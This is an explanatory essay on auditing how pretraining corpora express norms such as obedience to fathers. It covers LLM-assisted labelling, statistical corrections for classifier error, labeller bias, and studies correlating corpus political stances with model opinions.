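Studies of "authority" in texts measure at least three things: how often writers use words about authority, who gives orders to whom, and whether writers approve of obedience. These invented passages show how much the three can differ.

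| Passage | Authority words | Who commands whom | Approval of obedience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obedience makes a good soldier. | Yes | Nobody in particular | Yes |
| The captain told the boy to come down, and he came. | None | Captain commands boy, who obeys | Not stated |
| They disobeyed the governor, and the town still thanks them. | Yes | Governor commands townspeople, who refuse | No |

Dictionaries measure only vocabulary. To measure commands, an auditor could list verbs such as "order", "forbid" and "tell to", and use the sentence parsing described for gender roles to find who issued each command and who received it. A person or a language model would then have to read on to see whether the recipient obeyed, since the text often doesn't reveal this until several sentences later. The auditor might find that grown sons obey their fathers' orders in 70% of scenes in one kind of text and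 40% in another.

The success rate of commands describes the world in the text, and it is biased. Novelists have reason to write about refusals, because an order that everyone follows rarely makes a plot. Much authority also needs no command, as when a family waits for the father to sit down before eating. So a low success rate in fiction would not show that the author, or anyone else, placed little value on obedience.

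The goal of a norm audit is to measure approval, which requires judging the writer's stance, as in the codebook entry on fathers and sons. Vocabulary is also useful because it is easy to count across a whole corpus and shows where people discuss authority. Commands can reveal patterns that no writer openly defends, such as wives rarely giving orders to husbands.

### Objections to reading moral change from books

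A change in a word's meaning can be mistaken for a change in moral attitudes. "Gay" meant something like "spirited" in the nineteenth century and came to refer to homosexuality only in the 1930s. Xie and colleagues found the word morally irrelevant until modern times, but the public may have had strong views on homosexuality all along and expressed them in other words. An auditor can catch such cases by listing each word's nearest neighbours in every decade, and by tracking a concept through all the words that writers used for it in each period.

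The seed words could also shift in meaning. Xie and colleagues repeated their classification test for every decade from 1800 to 1999, and average accuracy stayed high, at 82% for relevance, 89% for polarity and 64% for category. This shows that the seed words remained close to others of their own class. It can't rule out that a whole class changed together, for instance if "obedience" and "duty" both came to sound old-fashioned rather than virtuous. Questionnaires don't depend on single words, but they bring in modern concepts, in this case Western ones. Chen and colleagues reduce this problem by using quotations from the period, though the choice of what to look for is still modern.

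Another objection is that the mix of books changes over time. Google Books drew mostly on university libraries, and in 2015 Eitan Pechenick, Christopher Danforth and Peter Dodds argued that scientific literature makes up a growing share of its English collection over the twentieth century. If scientific texts contain almost no moral words and their share rises from 10% to 30%, the measured frequency of moral words falls by about 22% (from 0.9 to 0.7 of its level in the other books), even though nobody has changed how they write.

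Wheeler and colleagues reply that some moral vocabularies became more common, which dilution would not cause. This is a fair defence of the rising curves, at least if the new scientific books were as neutral as they assume. More medical and psychological writing could itself have raised the count of words about harm. The reply is a weaker defence of the falling curves, since dilution would produce the same long decline in purity and general moral words seen before 1980. They also note that the collection reflects what publishers printed and not what people read, that it mixes countries whose influence rose and fell, and that books may lag events by up to a decade.

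Unlike a user of Google Books data, an auditor of a pretraining corpus has the documents themselves and can adjust for changes in the mix of texts. One way is to weight the rates for different kinds of text, as in a corpus-wide estimate from bins, but to use the same weights in every period. A change in the adjusted rate then can't come from more science or fewer sermons, though it could still come from changes within a kind of text, such as the arrival of cheap romances among the novels.

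The hardest objection to answer is that moral words can become rarer without morals weakening. People seldom state a norm that everyone around them follows. They start to write about obedience when somebody disobeys, which may be why authority words peaked in the late 1960s. Selin and Pelin Kesebir had earlier found that 37 of 50 virtue words became less frequent in American books over the twentieth century, but this does not show that Americans became less virtuous. *The illusion of moral decline* opens with the Roman historian Livy's complaint, made over 2,000 years ago, that morals were collapsing, and considers whether people everywhere share an illusion of decline. People who already feel that morals are declining will readily accept a fall in the frequency of moral words as evidence.

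Wheeler and colleagues avoid the inference by describing their results as changes in "cultural salience", meaning how much attention a subject gets. That may be enough for an auditor to choose which norms to examine. To claim that a norm weakened, the auditor also needs other evidence, such as a falling share of approving passages among those that mention it.

### What "period" means in a pretraining corpus

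Historians can place a book in its decade and compare it with its contemporaries, but a model trains on texts from different periods mixed together, such as an 1850 marriage manual, a 2015 novel set in 1850 and last year's forum posts. A chart of norms by decade therefore describes the people who wrote the texts rather than successive stages of the model, because by the end of training the model has learned from all the decades.

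As an example, Algee-Hewitt told Cousin that a general-purpose model can answer questions about how people in the nineteenth century understood the moon, but if the questions continue, the answers will eventually include something from the Apollo landings. Norms could leak between periods in the same way, and in both directions, so Victorian assumptions could also turn up in modern advice. Some researchers are trying to train models only on texts from before a chosen date, which would keep the periods apart, but far less historical text survives than a model normally needs.

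An auditor can still separate old norms from current ones by recording when someone wrote each passage and what that person was doing with the norm. The date should be when the person made the claim, not when any quoted words were first written, because people often endorse old words. For example, a preacher who quotes an ancient command to obey one's father and tells a congregation in 2020 to follow it expresses a current norm.

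| When written | What the writer does | How to count it |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1930 | Supports the norm | Old support |
| Before 1930 | Opposes the norm | Old opposition |
| Since 2000 | Supports the norm, perhaps by quoting an old text | Current support |
| Since 2000 | Reports that people used to hold it | Knowledge of an old norm |
| Since 2000 | Opposes the norm | Current opposition |
| Unknown | Any of these | Undated, reported separately |

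The years are only examples, and texts from between them need their own rows. Historical fiction should be dated by when it was written, but a character's view should have a separate label, as quotations do in the codebook.

For undated documents, the auditor could train a classifier on dated texts to estimate the date from spelling, vocabulary and mentions of things such as telegrams or smartphones. The classifier's inputs should exclude moral words. Otherwise it may learn that calls for obedience are typical of old texts, assign undated ones to the past, and so produce the decline that the auditor set out to measure.

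Dating the passages can show that a norm is more common in older text even though most of the passages supporting it are from later text. Suppose a sample of 100 million tokens includes 4 million from before 1930, with 60 passages that support obedience to fathers, and 96 million from later years, with 144 such passages. The older text has 15 supporting passages per million tokens, ten times the rate of 1.5 in the later text. But 71% of the supporting passages are from the later text, so removing all the older text would leave most of them in the sample.

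## Labelling millions of documents and correcting for errors

To sort passages by date and by what each writer does with a norm, auditors need to label every passage, and people can label only a few thousand. A language model can label many more, but using one on a whole corpus is usually too expensive. *LittleLearner* (2026) estimates that labelling all the educational web pages in FineWeb-Edu would cost about $46 million at Google's Gemini Flash prices. Auditors can instead have a language model label a sample, then train a much smaller classifier on those labels. Both models make mistakes, and when a norm is rare, most of the passages they flag may be false positives.

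### A pipeline for one norm

Suppose an auditor wants to know how often a corpus supports the norm that grown sons should obey their fathers. The auditor should first draw a check set, a random sample of passages that people label using the codebook. It is only for measuring errors, so nobody should use it to write prompts or train a classifier.

The check set has to come from the corpus itself. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest estimates the share of views that go to content that breaks its rules. Pinterest draws its validation examples with the same sampling design as the items it measures, because error rates from a more convenient set may not apply. Annotators also shouldn't see the model's labels. *Double Triangle Annotation* (2026) cites a study in which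 people who saw a model's suggestion tended to defer to it and worked no faster.

The next step is a fast filter, such as a search for passages that mention both a father and a son. If the filter removes 95% of the passages that don't support the norm, and the labeller wrongly flags 5% of the rest, only 0.25% of the passages that don't support the norm are wrongly flagged. But the filter also removes "At forty he still did whatever the old man wanted", which contains neither word. If it keeps 70% of the true cases and the labeller finds 90% of those, the pipeline finds only 63%. The check set should therefore include passages that the filter rejected. Dobi and colleagues avoid this loss by using a fast risk score only to set each item's chance of entering the sample. They then weight each sampled item by the inverse of that chance.

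The language model labels the remaining passages, with the codebook as its prompt. In the tests by Becker and colleagues, the best of five models had an F1 score, averaged over the two categories, of 0.55 with minimal instructions and 0.78 with a prompt based on the full annotation manual. Adding ten examples didn't consistently help.

Finally, the auditor trains a small classifier on these labels and runs it over the corpus. Wettig and colleagues trained a 140-million-parameter classifier to match the probabilities that a 405-billion-parameter model gave each category. These probabilities carry more information than the larger model's top choice alone. *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025) describes a 500-million-parameter classifier that labelled 23.6 billion documents in about 90,000 processor-hours. Its agreement with other annotators was within 3% of that of the larger model it was trained to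 imitate.

Smaller classifiers can lose more accuracy. *Unlocking Latent Value* (2026) tested one with 73 million parameters that reads only a document's first 512 tokens. It lost 7.5% in accuracy overall, 17.4% on document type, and only 2.1% on timeliness, which is usually clear from the opening. This classifier would miss a rule about sons in the last paragraph of a long sermon, so the auditor should split documents into passages before labelling them.

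### Protected groups and regard

*Bias Analysis and Mitigation through Protected Attribute Detection and Regard Classification* (2025) applied a similar pipeline to pretraining data. It starts with keywords for protected attributes such as ethnicity. Because many of these words are ambiguous ("white" can describe a person or a wall), a second step determines which sense is meant. A classifier then labels the regard, or how positively or negatively the text describes the group.

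An auditor who uses this design should measure the accuracy of both steps against human labels. If a language model labels the training data for the regard classifier, testing the classifier against more of that model's labels shows only how well it reproduces them, and any mistakes it has learned from the model count as correct.

The researchers use the labels to study the stereotypes associated with each attribute. If the pipeline found that many mentions of white people had negative regard, those mentions could include both hostility to white people and articles condemning white supremacists. The result therefore wouldn't show what the writers thought people should do. The researchers propose using such labels to rebalance a corpus in which negative descriptions of a group are too common.

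### The prevalence correction

Two numbers describe a labeller's errors. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that it flags, and specificity is the share of all other passages that it correctly leaves unflagged. If the true share is p, the observed share is the sum of the correct and the mistaken flags:

observed = sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)

Collecting the terms in p gives

observed = (1 − specificity) + (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × p

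and therefore

p = (observed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Statisticians call this the Rogan–Gladen correction, after a 1978 paper. If a classifier with a sensitivity of 0.80 flags 4% of 100,000 passages, the estimate of the true share depends heavily on the classifier's specificity.

| Specificity | True share | Mistakes among the 4,000 flagged passages |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 3.8% | 962 |
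| 0.98 | 2.6% | 1,949 |
| 0.97 | 1.3% | 2,961 |
| 0.96 | 0% | 4,000 |

Lowering the specificity from 0.98 to 0.97 halves the corrected share. Below 0.96, the formula gives a negative share, which means either the estimated specificity is too low or the observed share is low by chance.

For rare norms, sensitivity matters much less than avoiding false positives. Dobi and colleagues show that if 0.1% of items are true cases and a model wrongly flags just 0.1% of the others, about half of all flags are wrong. They therefore write their prompts mainly to avoid false positives.

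The correction can also matter for common categories. *Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability* (2026) examined 2,977 UK police incident logs for signs of mental ill health. The model found them in 29.4% of incidents. Adjusting for its errors by simulation lowered the estimate to 22.9% (95% interval 19.4% to 26.7%).

### How many human labels it takes

The auditor has to estimate specificity from the check set, and a small set doesn't give a precise enough estimate. With 500 passages that don't support the norm and a specificity of 0.98, the 95% margin of error is about 1.2 percentage points, so the auditor couldn't distinguish 0.98 from 0.97. With 3,000 such passages, the margin is about half a point.

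A newer method, prediction-powered inference, doesn't need sensitivity or specificity. The auditor takes the share of the large sample that the model flags and subtracts the amount by which the model overcounts in the check set. If the model flags 120 of 3,000 check passages and people flag 77, it overcounts by 1.4 points, so a flagged share of 4% in the large sample becomes 2.6%. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that this method has a smaller variance than the Rogan–Gladen correction in large samples. A tuned version, PPI++, gives the model's labels only partial weight.

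Their formulas give the following margins for the example with a specificity of 0.98, a check set of 3,000, and a model-labelled sample large enough that its sampling error is negligible.

| Method | 95% margin around 2.6%, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Human labels only | ±0.57 |
| Rogan–Gladen correction | ±0.70 |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±0.56 |
| PPI++ | ±0.44 |

Millions of model labels therefore add little to the 3,000 human ones, and with the Rogan–Gladen correction the estimate is worse than one based on the human labels alone. An auditor who wants a single corpus-wide figure might do better to pay for more human labels. The model is more useful for finding passages to read and for comparing many kinds of text when its errors are similar in all of them.

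### Accuracy on moral content and old texts

A specificity of 0.98 is optimistic for moral labels. *Beyond Human Judgment* (Skorski and Landowska, 2025) tested three large models on more than 100,000 tweets, Reddit comments and news passages that people had labelled by moral foundation. Among texts that did not concern authority, Claude Sonnet 4 wrongly flagged it in 17% of Reddit comments, 18% of news passages and 25% of tweets. If 3% of Reddit comments truly concerned authority, the model would flag about 19%. Newer models may do better, but they would need a far lower false-positive rate to measure a rare norm without a filter.

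Skorski and Landowska judge the models favourably because they missed far fewer true cases than the average human annotator (19% compared with 53%). When an independent expert reviewed posts in which the models had found much more moral content than people had, the expert mostly agreed with the models' labels. But one of their examples of moral language that people missed is a post telling the owner of a stolen cat to call the police, which Claude labelled as authority. An auditor measuring obedience would probably agree with the annotators. Becker and colleagues' models also often mistook neutral or quoted uses of words such as "duty" for moralizing, and missed demands that the writer only implied.

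Models are good at labelling grammar in historical text but much worse at labelling attitudes. In *Ground Truth Generation for Multilingual Historical NLP using LLMs* (2025), GPT-4o correctly identified the part of speech of 96% of words in historical French. In *Approaches to Analysing Historical Newspapers Using LLMs* (2026), Dobranić, Munda and colleagues had models judge whether Slovene newspapers from around 1900 mentioned groups such as Germans positively, negatively or neutrally. The model they chose labelled 69.5% of 371 test mentions correctly, but labelling every mention neutral would have been correct for 77%. The model labelled about 25% of the mentions as negative, while people labelled 12% as negative.

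Errors can also vary with a text's age. In *LLMs as annotators*, Zhao, Siro and Hollink (2026) found that models labelling historical Dutch texts too often marked terms for identities and colonies as offensive, and too seldom marked words whose meaning had shifted. A model might also apply present-day norms to old passages. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (Underwood, 2025) raises this risk for historical research generally. If errors change from decade to decade, a chart of the labels can show a trend that isn't in the texts.

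### Errors that differ between groups

The same problem affects comparisons between groups. If support for obeying fathers is equally common in passages about sons and daughters, and the classifier has a sensitivity of 0.80 for both but makes more false positives for daughters, that support will appear more common in the passages about daughters.

| | Sons | Daughters |
|---|---|---|
| True share | 2.0% | 2.0% |
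| Specificity | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Observed share | 3.6% | 5.5% |
| Corrected with the average specificity, 0.97 | 0.7% | 3.3% |
| Corrected with each group's own specificity | 2.0% | 2.0% |

Correcting both groups with the same specificity produces a much larger false difference than making no correction. The auditor therefore needs a large enough check set for each group, which can double the cost of labelling.

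Knowing why error rates differ between groups is also useful. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026), the model GLM wrongly labelled 10.4% of harmless statements about Black people as hate speech, and at most 3.6% of those about any other group. But eight of its thirteen mistakes about Black people involved reclaimed slurs, which the test included only for some groups. When sentences differed only in the group named, the gap in false positives nearly vanished, but gaps in missed hate speech remained. Whatever the cause, a gap in error rates will distort a count if the corpus has the same mix of statements as the test.

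Refusals can also distort estimates of how common a norm is. *Who Gets Counted?* (2026), a paper on models that guess people's demographic group from their names, predicts that refusals will fall more heavily on some groups than on others. In a norm audit, a labeller might refuse passages that recommend beating a disobedient wife, which would make the norm look rarer than it is.

### Disagreement between annotators

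All these corrections treat the human label as the truth, but annotators often disagree about moral content, and their disagreement is partly consistent. *Learning Moral Diversity* (2026) modelled individual annotators and found that some regularly applied moral labels more readily than others. Two annotators who were similarly ready to apply the care label could have opposite tendencies on fairness, so an auditor can't call an annotator strict or lenient overall.

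Skorski and Landowska estimated each annotator's error rates together with the most probable label for each text, rather than taking a majority vote, so that more reliable annotators counted for more. This works well when disagreement comes from carelessness, but when annotators read the norm differently, the auditor should report a separate estimate for each reading. If cautious annotators find support for paternal authority in 2% of passages and others find it in 5%, the range is more informative than an average of 3.5%.

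Who the annotators are may matter as well. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) compared a model's labels with those of people from different demographic groups. On two datasets, the model's error rate didn't differ significantly between groups. On a third, its labels differed from those of Black evaluators 38% of the time and from those of other ethnic groups 23% to 30% of the time. A check set with few Black evaluators would have made the model seem more accurate.

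### A labeller with norms of its own

Post-training gives language models norms about what to say, and these can affect how they label other people's norms. In *Two Wrongs, No Right*, Kotte (2026) had three models label tweets about abortion, 67.5% of which opposed it. One model labelled 27.9% as opposed and the other two 43.9%, because they labelled many of the opposing tweets as neutral. None of the four prompts Kotte tried fixed the problem. These models have only 7 billion parameters each, so the size of the error probably doesn't carry over to current ones, but a larger model that has learned to sound balanced could still make the same kind of error.

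A classifier can get the total right and still be biased. One of Kotte's models estimated that 43.0% of another set of tweets were hate speech, which was exactly right, but only because its errors cancelled out. It had missed 32% of the hateful tweets and flagged 24% of the non-hateful ones. With the same error rates, it would have labelled 28% of tweets as hate speech in a set where only 10% were.

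If an auditor uses one model to label both a corpus and the answers of a model trained on that corpus, the labeller may mark strong views as neutral in both. The corpus and the answers would then seem to match even if they differed. A second labeller from another company helps only if its biases differ, and all three of Kotte's models erred in the same direction on abortion.

It should help to ask the model for facts, such as who gives the order and whether the son obeys, instead of verdicts. The auditor can also swap "son" for "daughter" in a passage and see whether the label changes. Both methods still require human labels made without seeing the model's, because no other part of the pipeline is independent of the model's norms. Quotations need special attention. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, a model called MiniMax misjudged 27 of 173 statements that quoted hate speech to challenge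 it. Its explanations mentioned the quotation but still treated the wording as hateful.

### What to ask of a prevalence figure

An auditor's choice of model and prompt can determine the result. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) repeated 37 annotation tasks from published social science with 18 models and used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses. Even the best models led to a wrong conclusion about 31% of the time. When there was no real effect, the researchers could get a statistically significant result in 94% of cases just by choosing among the models and a few rewordings of the prompt. High agreement between human annotators didn't reduce the risk.

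Before believing that some percentage of a corpus supports a norm, a reader should therefore ask for the following:

- The size of the check set, how the auditor drew it, and whether it includes passages that the filter rejected.
- The uncorrected share, along with the sensitivity and specificity of the final classifier, measured against people. Pinterest's rule of thumb is to apply the correction once the false positive rate exceeds about a tenth of the observed share.
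- The counts behind those rates. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a specificity of 0.968 rests on three mistakes in 94 cases, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.91 to 0.99.
- An interval that includes the uncertainty in the error rates. *AuAu* (2026), a test of authoritarian leanings in language models, does this by repeatedly resampling the human-labelled examples along with the data.
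- Separate error rates for every group, period or kind of text that the auditor compares.
- The number of refusals and unusable answers, and what the auditor did with them.
- Results from at least one other model and several prompts, with the main choice fixed in advance.
- Fifty or so flagged passages, chosen at random, with enough context for the reader to judge them.

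## Testing whether corpus content tracks model opinions

Researchers test whether a corpus predicts a model's opinions by scoring the same issues in the training documents and in the model's answers, then checking whether the scores correlate. The two most direct tests so far concern politics, one covering eight policy issues and the other 32 court cases. Both found a clear correlation, but it's much less certain that each model's opinions reflected its own corpus.

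### One scale for documents and answers

Ceron and colleagues had a language model label sampled documents as supporting, opposing or neutral on each policy issue. If S documents support a policy and O oppose it, a natural score for the corpus is

stance = (S − O) / (S + O)

which runs from −1 (all opposed) to 1 (all in favour) and ignores neutral documents.

The models' scores come from their responses to statements in European voting advice applications, websites that ask voters whether they agree with various proposals and match them with parties. Each statement is coded by which policies agreeing with it supports or opposes. For example, agreeing that the country should admit more refugees would count against restrictive migration policy. The model's stance on an issue is its average over the relevant statements, on the same scale from −1 to 1.

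*Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?* (Weeber, Ceron and Padó, 2025) describes the collection of 239 statements. Only 16 concern restrictive migration policy, while 55 concern liberal economic policy. A model that in effect tossed a coin for each statement would usually score between −0.49 and 0.49 on migration, but between −0.26 and 0.26 on economic policy.

An alternative is to let the model answer in its own words. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, asked 550 questions on 11 topics, collected five answers to each, and had GPT-4o classify every answer as supporting, neutral or opposing. They ran the same classifier on training examples about the same topics. Free-form answers are closer to how people use chatbots, but the comparison relies on a single classifier to label both the answers and the training examples.

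### How wording disturbs the answers

A model may change its answer when a question changes slightly. *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent* (Kamal, Patwary and colleagues, 2026) varied the wording, layout and answer options of factual and opinion questions for four families of models. Consistency, measured as the share of variants that produced a model's most common answer, averaged 0.849 for factual questions and 0.787 for opinions. Rephrasing the instructions had little effect (0.888 for opinions), but reordering the options reduced consistency to 0.485 for facts and 0.328 for opinions. The figure for facts is surprisingly low, since a model that can answer a question correctly should usually choose the same answer wherever it is listed. Part of the drop may come from how the researchers matched answers after reordering.

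Other studies found smaller but still substantial effects. In *Political Persuasion and Endorsement in Large Language Models* (2026), rewording a question and reversing its five-point scale changed models' ratings of tweets by an average of 1.05 points and their ratings of news by 0.81. Overall patterns seem to be more stable than single answers. In *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026), models voted on parliamentary motions. Smaller models sometimes switched sides when the wording changed, but the models' general ideological positions stayed the same.

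An auditor should average over many statements and wordings, and discard models that answer too inconsistently. Weeber and colleagues tested 15 instruction-tuned models and kept only the six that passed at least half of their robustness tests.

Base models are the most relevant to a test of pretraining data and the hardest to question. Lerner and Yvon (2026), in *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties*, cite a study that found base models' survey answers too dependent on wording to measure bias at all. Their own method asks no questions. It measures how well a model predicts texts from different parties, using perplexity:

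PPL(t) = 2^(−(1/L) log₂ P(t))

where P(t) is the probability the model gives to a text t of L tokens. If the model gives every token a probability of 1/8, the perplexity is 8, and a lower value means that the text is easier to predict. Across ten models and 37 languages, texts from far-right and nationalist parties had higher perplexity than texts from social democrats. The ranking doesn't run neatly from left to right. In Portugal the Socialist Party was the easiest to predict, while the radical-left Bloco de Esquerda and the far-right Chega were among the hardest.

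Perplexity avoids the problem of prompts, but it measures familiarity rather than agreement. A party's phrases could have low perplexity because its opponents often quote them.

### Eight policy issues

Ceron and colleagues studied six datasets used to train three model families. Four come from successive stages of OLMo 3's training (pretraining, midtraining, SFT and DPO). The other two are RefinedWeb, used for Falcon2, and the Pile, used for Pythia.

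Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in both the pretraining corpora and the post-training data, by ratios ranging from 1.66 in the midtraining data to about 6.3 in the SFT data. Political documents made up a smaller share of the post-training data than of the pretraining corpora (2.46% against 5.4% on average), but those in the post-training data were more one-sided.

These ratios come from a classifier that combined the labels of two language models, each about 70% accurate on a test set of news articles. Each model identified only about half of the left-leaning articles but about 70% of the right-leaning ones, and usually labeled the ones it missed as neutral, so the true ratios may be higher.

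As a check, Ceron and colleagues counted documents from news outlets with a known leaning. Left-leaning outlets supplied 1.09% of Dolma 3 and right-leaning ones 0.20%. The researchers call this check classifier-free, but it counted only documents that the classifier had already labelled left or right. Their list of outlets also had 74 left-leaning entries and only 20 right-leaning ones.

They tested the stance labels for the eight policy issues on 200 hand-labelled documents per issue. Qwen3.6-27B, one of the two labellers tested, had an average precision (the share of its labels that were correct) of 0.77 and an average sensitivity of 0.88. The table shows how many of the documents that took a side supported each policy, calculated from their published counts.

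| Policy issue | Usual supporters | Support in RefinedWeb | Support in the Pile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expanded environmental protection | Left | 79% | 77% |
| Liberal society, such as minority rights and gender equality | Left | 76% | 75% |
| Expanded social welfare state | Left | 68% | 68% |
| Open foreign policy | Left | 61% | 59% |
| Restrictive migration policy | Right | 46% | 46% |
| Law and order | Right | 43% | 42% |
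| Restrictive financial policy | Right | 29% | 27% |
| Liberal economic policy | Right | 26% | 27% |

The models' stances mostly matched this pattern, favouring the four left-wing policies, opposing three of the right-wing ones, and showing little preference on law and order. Ceron and colleagues then correlated each model's eight stances with those in its training data.

| Model | Training data | Correlation | 95% interval |
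|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 base | Dolma 3 | 0.92 | 0.62 to 0.99 |
| OLMo 3 base | Midtraining data | 0.91 | 0.59 to 0.98 |
| OLMo 3 after SFT | SFT data | 0.96 | 0.80 to 0.99 |
| OLMo 3 after DPO | DPO data | 0.93 | 0.67 to 0.99 |
| OLMo 3 Instruct | DPO data | 0.93 | 0.67 to 0.99 |
| Falcon2 | RefinedWeb | 0.88 | 0.46 to 0.98 |
| Pythia | The Pile | 0.66 | −0.09 to 0.93 |

The average correlation is 0.88, but five of the seven rows come from one model family. If each family counts once, using its base model and main pretraining corpus, the average is 0.82. Pythia's correlation is not statistically significant, which Ceron and colleagues attribute to its many invalid answers. Pythia was also the only model that leaned slightly towards restrictive migration policy, although the Pile supports that policy no more than RefinedWeb does.

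### Thirty-two Supreme Court cases

*Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?* (Xu, Santosh and colleagues, 2025) covers more issues and adds a comparison with public opinion. It uses 32 US Supreme Court cases on subjects such as abortion, gun control and voting rights. For each case, a survey had asked at least 1,500 Americans whether they agreed with the Court.

To score the training data, the researchers searched five corpora for keywords and the names of the parties to each case. Llama 3 70B then rated each document's support for the Court's decision from 1 to 5. Its ratings had a rank correlation of 0.68 with a human annotator's. To score the models, they asked all eight about every case 30 times, using six versions of the prompt, and recorded how often each model sided with the Court.

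Two post-trained versions of the first OLMo model had correlations of 0.57 and 0.63 with Dolma, the corpus they were trained on. Most models had no significant correlation with the public as a whole, with Democrats or with Republicans.

A larger correlation with Dolma than with the public could still be due to chance. The usual test for comparing two correlations assumes that they come from separate data, but here both involve the same model's answers. Xu and colleagues therefore used the Williams test. Let r₁₂ be the correlation between model and corpus, r₁₃ between model and public, and r₂₃ between corpus and public, over n cases. The standard form of the test is

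t = (r₁₂ − r₁₃) √[ (n − 1)(1 + r₂₃) / ( 2K(n − 1)/(n − 3) + ¼(r₁₂ + r₁₃)²(1 − r₂₃)³ ) ]

with K = 1 − r₁₂² − r₁₃² − r₂₃² + 2r₁₂r₁₃r₂₃. The result is compared with a t distribution with n − 3 degrees of freedom. (The formula printed by Xu and colleagues has 1 + r₁₂ in the numerator, which appears to be a misprint.)

By this test, both OLMo models matched Dolma significantly better than they matched the surveyed groups. Llama 3 70B had a correlation of 0.53 with RedPajama, an approximation of its training data, and 0.48 with Democrats, but the difference was not significant. Llama 3 70B had also rated the documents, so its opinions might have influenced both sides of its comparison.

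A model's opinions can apparently match Dolma even if the model wasn't trained on it. GPT-4o also matched Dolma significantly better than it matched people, although OpenAI has not disclosed its training data. Six of the eight models correlated significantly with Dolma, including Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 3. The other two, T0 and the multilingual BLOOMZ, did not correlate significantly with their own corpora either.

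### Its own corpus or the web in general

Eight issues are too few for a precise correlation. The usual way to calculate an interval is to convert r to

z = ½ ln[(1 + r)/(1 − r)]

which has a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3). For r = 0.88 and n = 8, z is 1.38 and the standard error is 0.45, so the 95% interval for z runs from 0.50 to 2.25. Converted back, that is a correlation between 0.46 and 0.98. The 32 court cases give a narrower interval, from 0.36 to 0.80 for the correlation of 0.63.

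The formula also treats the issues as independent, but someone who supports a larger welfare state usually supports environmental protection too. A forecast based only on knowing that RefinedWeb leaned left, with 100% support for the four left-wing policies and 0% for the others, would have a correlation of 0.91 with RefinedWeb's actual stances, slightly higher than Falcon2's 0.88. Most of Falcon2's correlation could therefore come from the model and the corpus both leaning left.

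Ceron and colleagues offer some evidence of a closer match between corpora and models. Law and order is the issue with the weakest stance in most of their datasets and the weakest preference among models. But in RefinedWeb and the Pile, opinion is split even more evenly on migration than on law and order, and most of the models clearly oppose restricting migration.

A more serious problem is that the four pretraining corpora have very similar stances, with an average correlation of 0.96 between them. A model that matches one must also match the others. If a model has a correlation of a with one corpus, and that corpus has a correlation of b with another, then the model's correlation with the second corpus has to lie within

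ab ± √[(1 − a²)(1 − b²)]

Falcon2 correlates with RefinedWeb at 0.88, and RefinedWeb correlates with the Pile at 0.997. Falcon2's correlation with the Pile, which it never trained on, must therefore be between about 0.84 and 0.91, so the published result can't show that Falcon2 follows RefinedWeb rather than web text in general.

The Williams test could help here, but it would need more issues. Suppose Falcon2's answers correlated at 0.80 with Dolma 3, which correlates at 0.956 with RefinedWeb. With eight issues, t would be 1.33, well below the 2.57 needed for significance.

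Studying the issues on which corpora disagree would be more informative. For example, the stance on liberal economic policy is about twice as strong in some pretraining corpora as in others. If the models trained on them differed in the same way, that would be much better evidence that each model follows its own corpus. Something else could still explain the match, and only experiments that alter the training data can rule that out.

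An auditor who only needs a proxy for a closed model's corpus can ignore the distinction, but one who wants to know whether removing certain documents would change a model needs evidence about that model's own data.

### Post-training as a rival explanation

Ceron and colleagues found that post-training data also correlates with model opinions, at 0.93 to 0.96, while Xu and colleagues found no significant correlation. However, only 15 of the 32 court cases had relevant documents in OLMo's SFT data, and only 10 had any in its preference data. To be significant, a correlation had to exceed 0.51 for the SFT data or 0.63 for the preference data, so the tests could have missed one as strong as the correlation between OLMo and Dolma.

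The positive result is also hard to interpret because OLMo 3's post-training data leans the same way as its pretraining data. The model's answers would match the post-training data even if post-training had taught the model no opinions.

Bhatia and colleagues fine-tuned the same base models on different datasets. After a small Llama 3 model was trained on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, its share of neutral answers about immigration rose by 38 percentage points. After the same base model was trained on Alpaca, a set of synthetic instructions, the neutral share rose by 1 point and support for immigration rose by 15. Both fine-tuned models had the same pretraining corpus, so an audit of that corpus would have predicted the same opinions for both.

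Preference optimization changed these stances much less, because the preferred and rejected answers in the usual datasets tend to express similar positions. It can have a larger effect when the answers clearly differ. Weeber and colleagues used DPO with English party manifestos to move two models politically left or right, and the models' opinions shifted in all five languages tested.

Lerner and Yvon, by contrast, suggest that political fairness comes from pretraining, because the relative perplexity of each party's texts was almost the same before and after instruction tuning, with a correlation of 0.99. These findings are compatible because fine-tuning can change which side a model takes when asked without changing how well it predicts what each party would say.

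Post-training can also narrow the range of views a model expresses. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, explain why with a standard result about reinforcement learning. If training rewards answers but penalises departures from the base model, the best policy gives an answer y a probability proportional to

P_base(y) × exp(β r(y))

where r(y) is the reward and β is larger when the penalty is weaker. Suppose a base model expresses one view 40% of the time and its opposite 60% of the time, and β is 10. If the first view earns a reward just 0.5 higher, its probability rises to 99%.

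Dierking and colleagues trained three models towards one side of cultural disagreements, such as individualism against collectivism. The models soon took that side by default, even on topics absent from the training. With more training, they also became worse at arguing for the other side when told to, mostly because they could no longer identify which answer expressed it. The training was deliberately one-sided, so it doesn't show how far the range of views expressed by any deployed model has narrowed. But the results mean that a norm could be common in a corpus and in the base model, yet almost absent from the assistant's answers.

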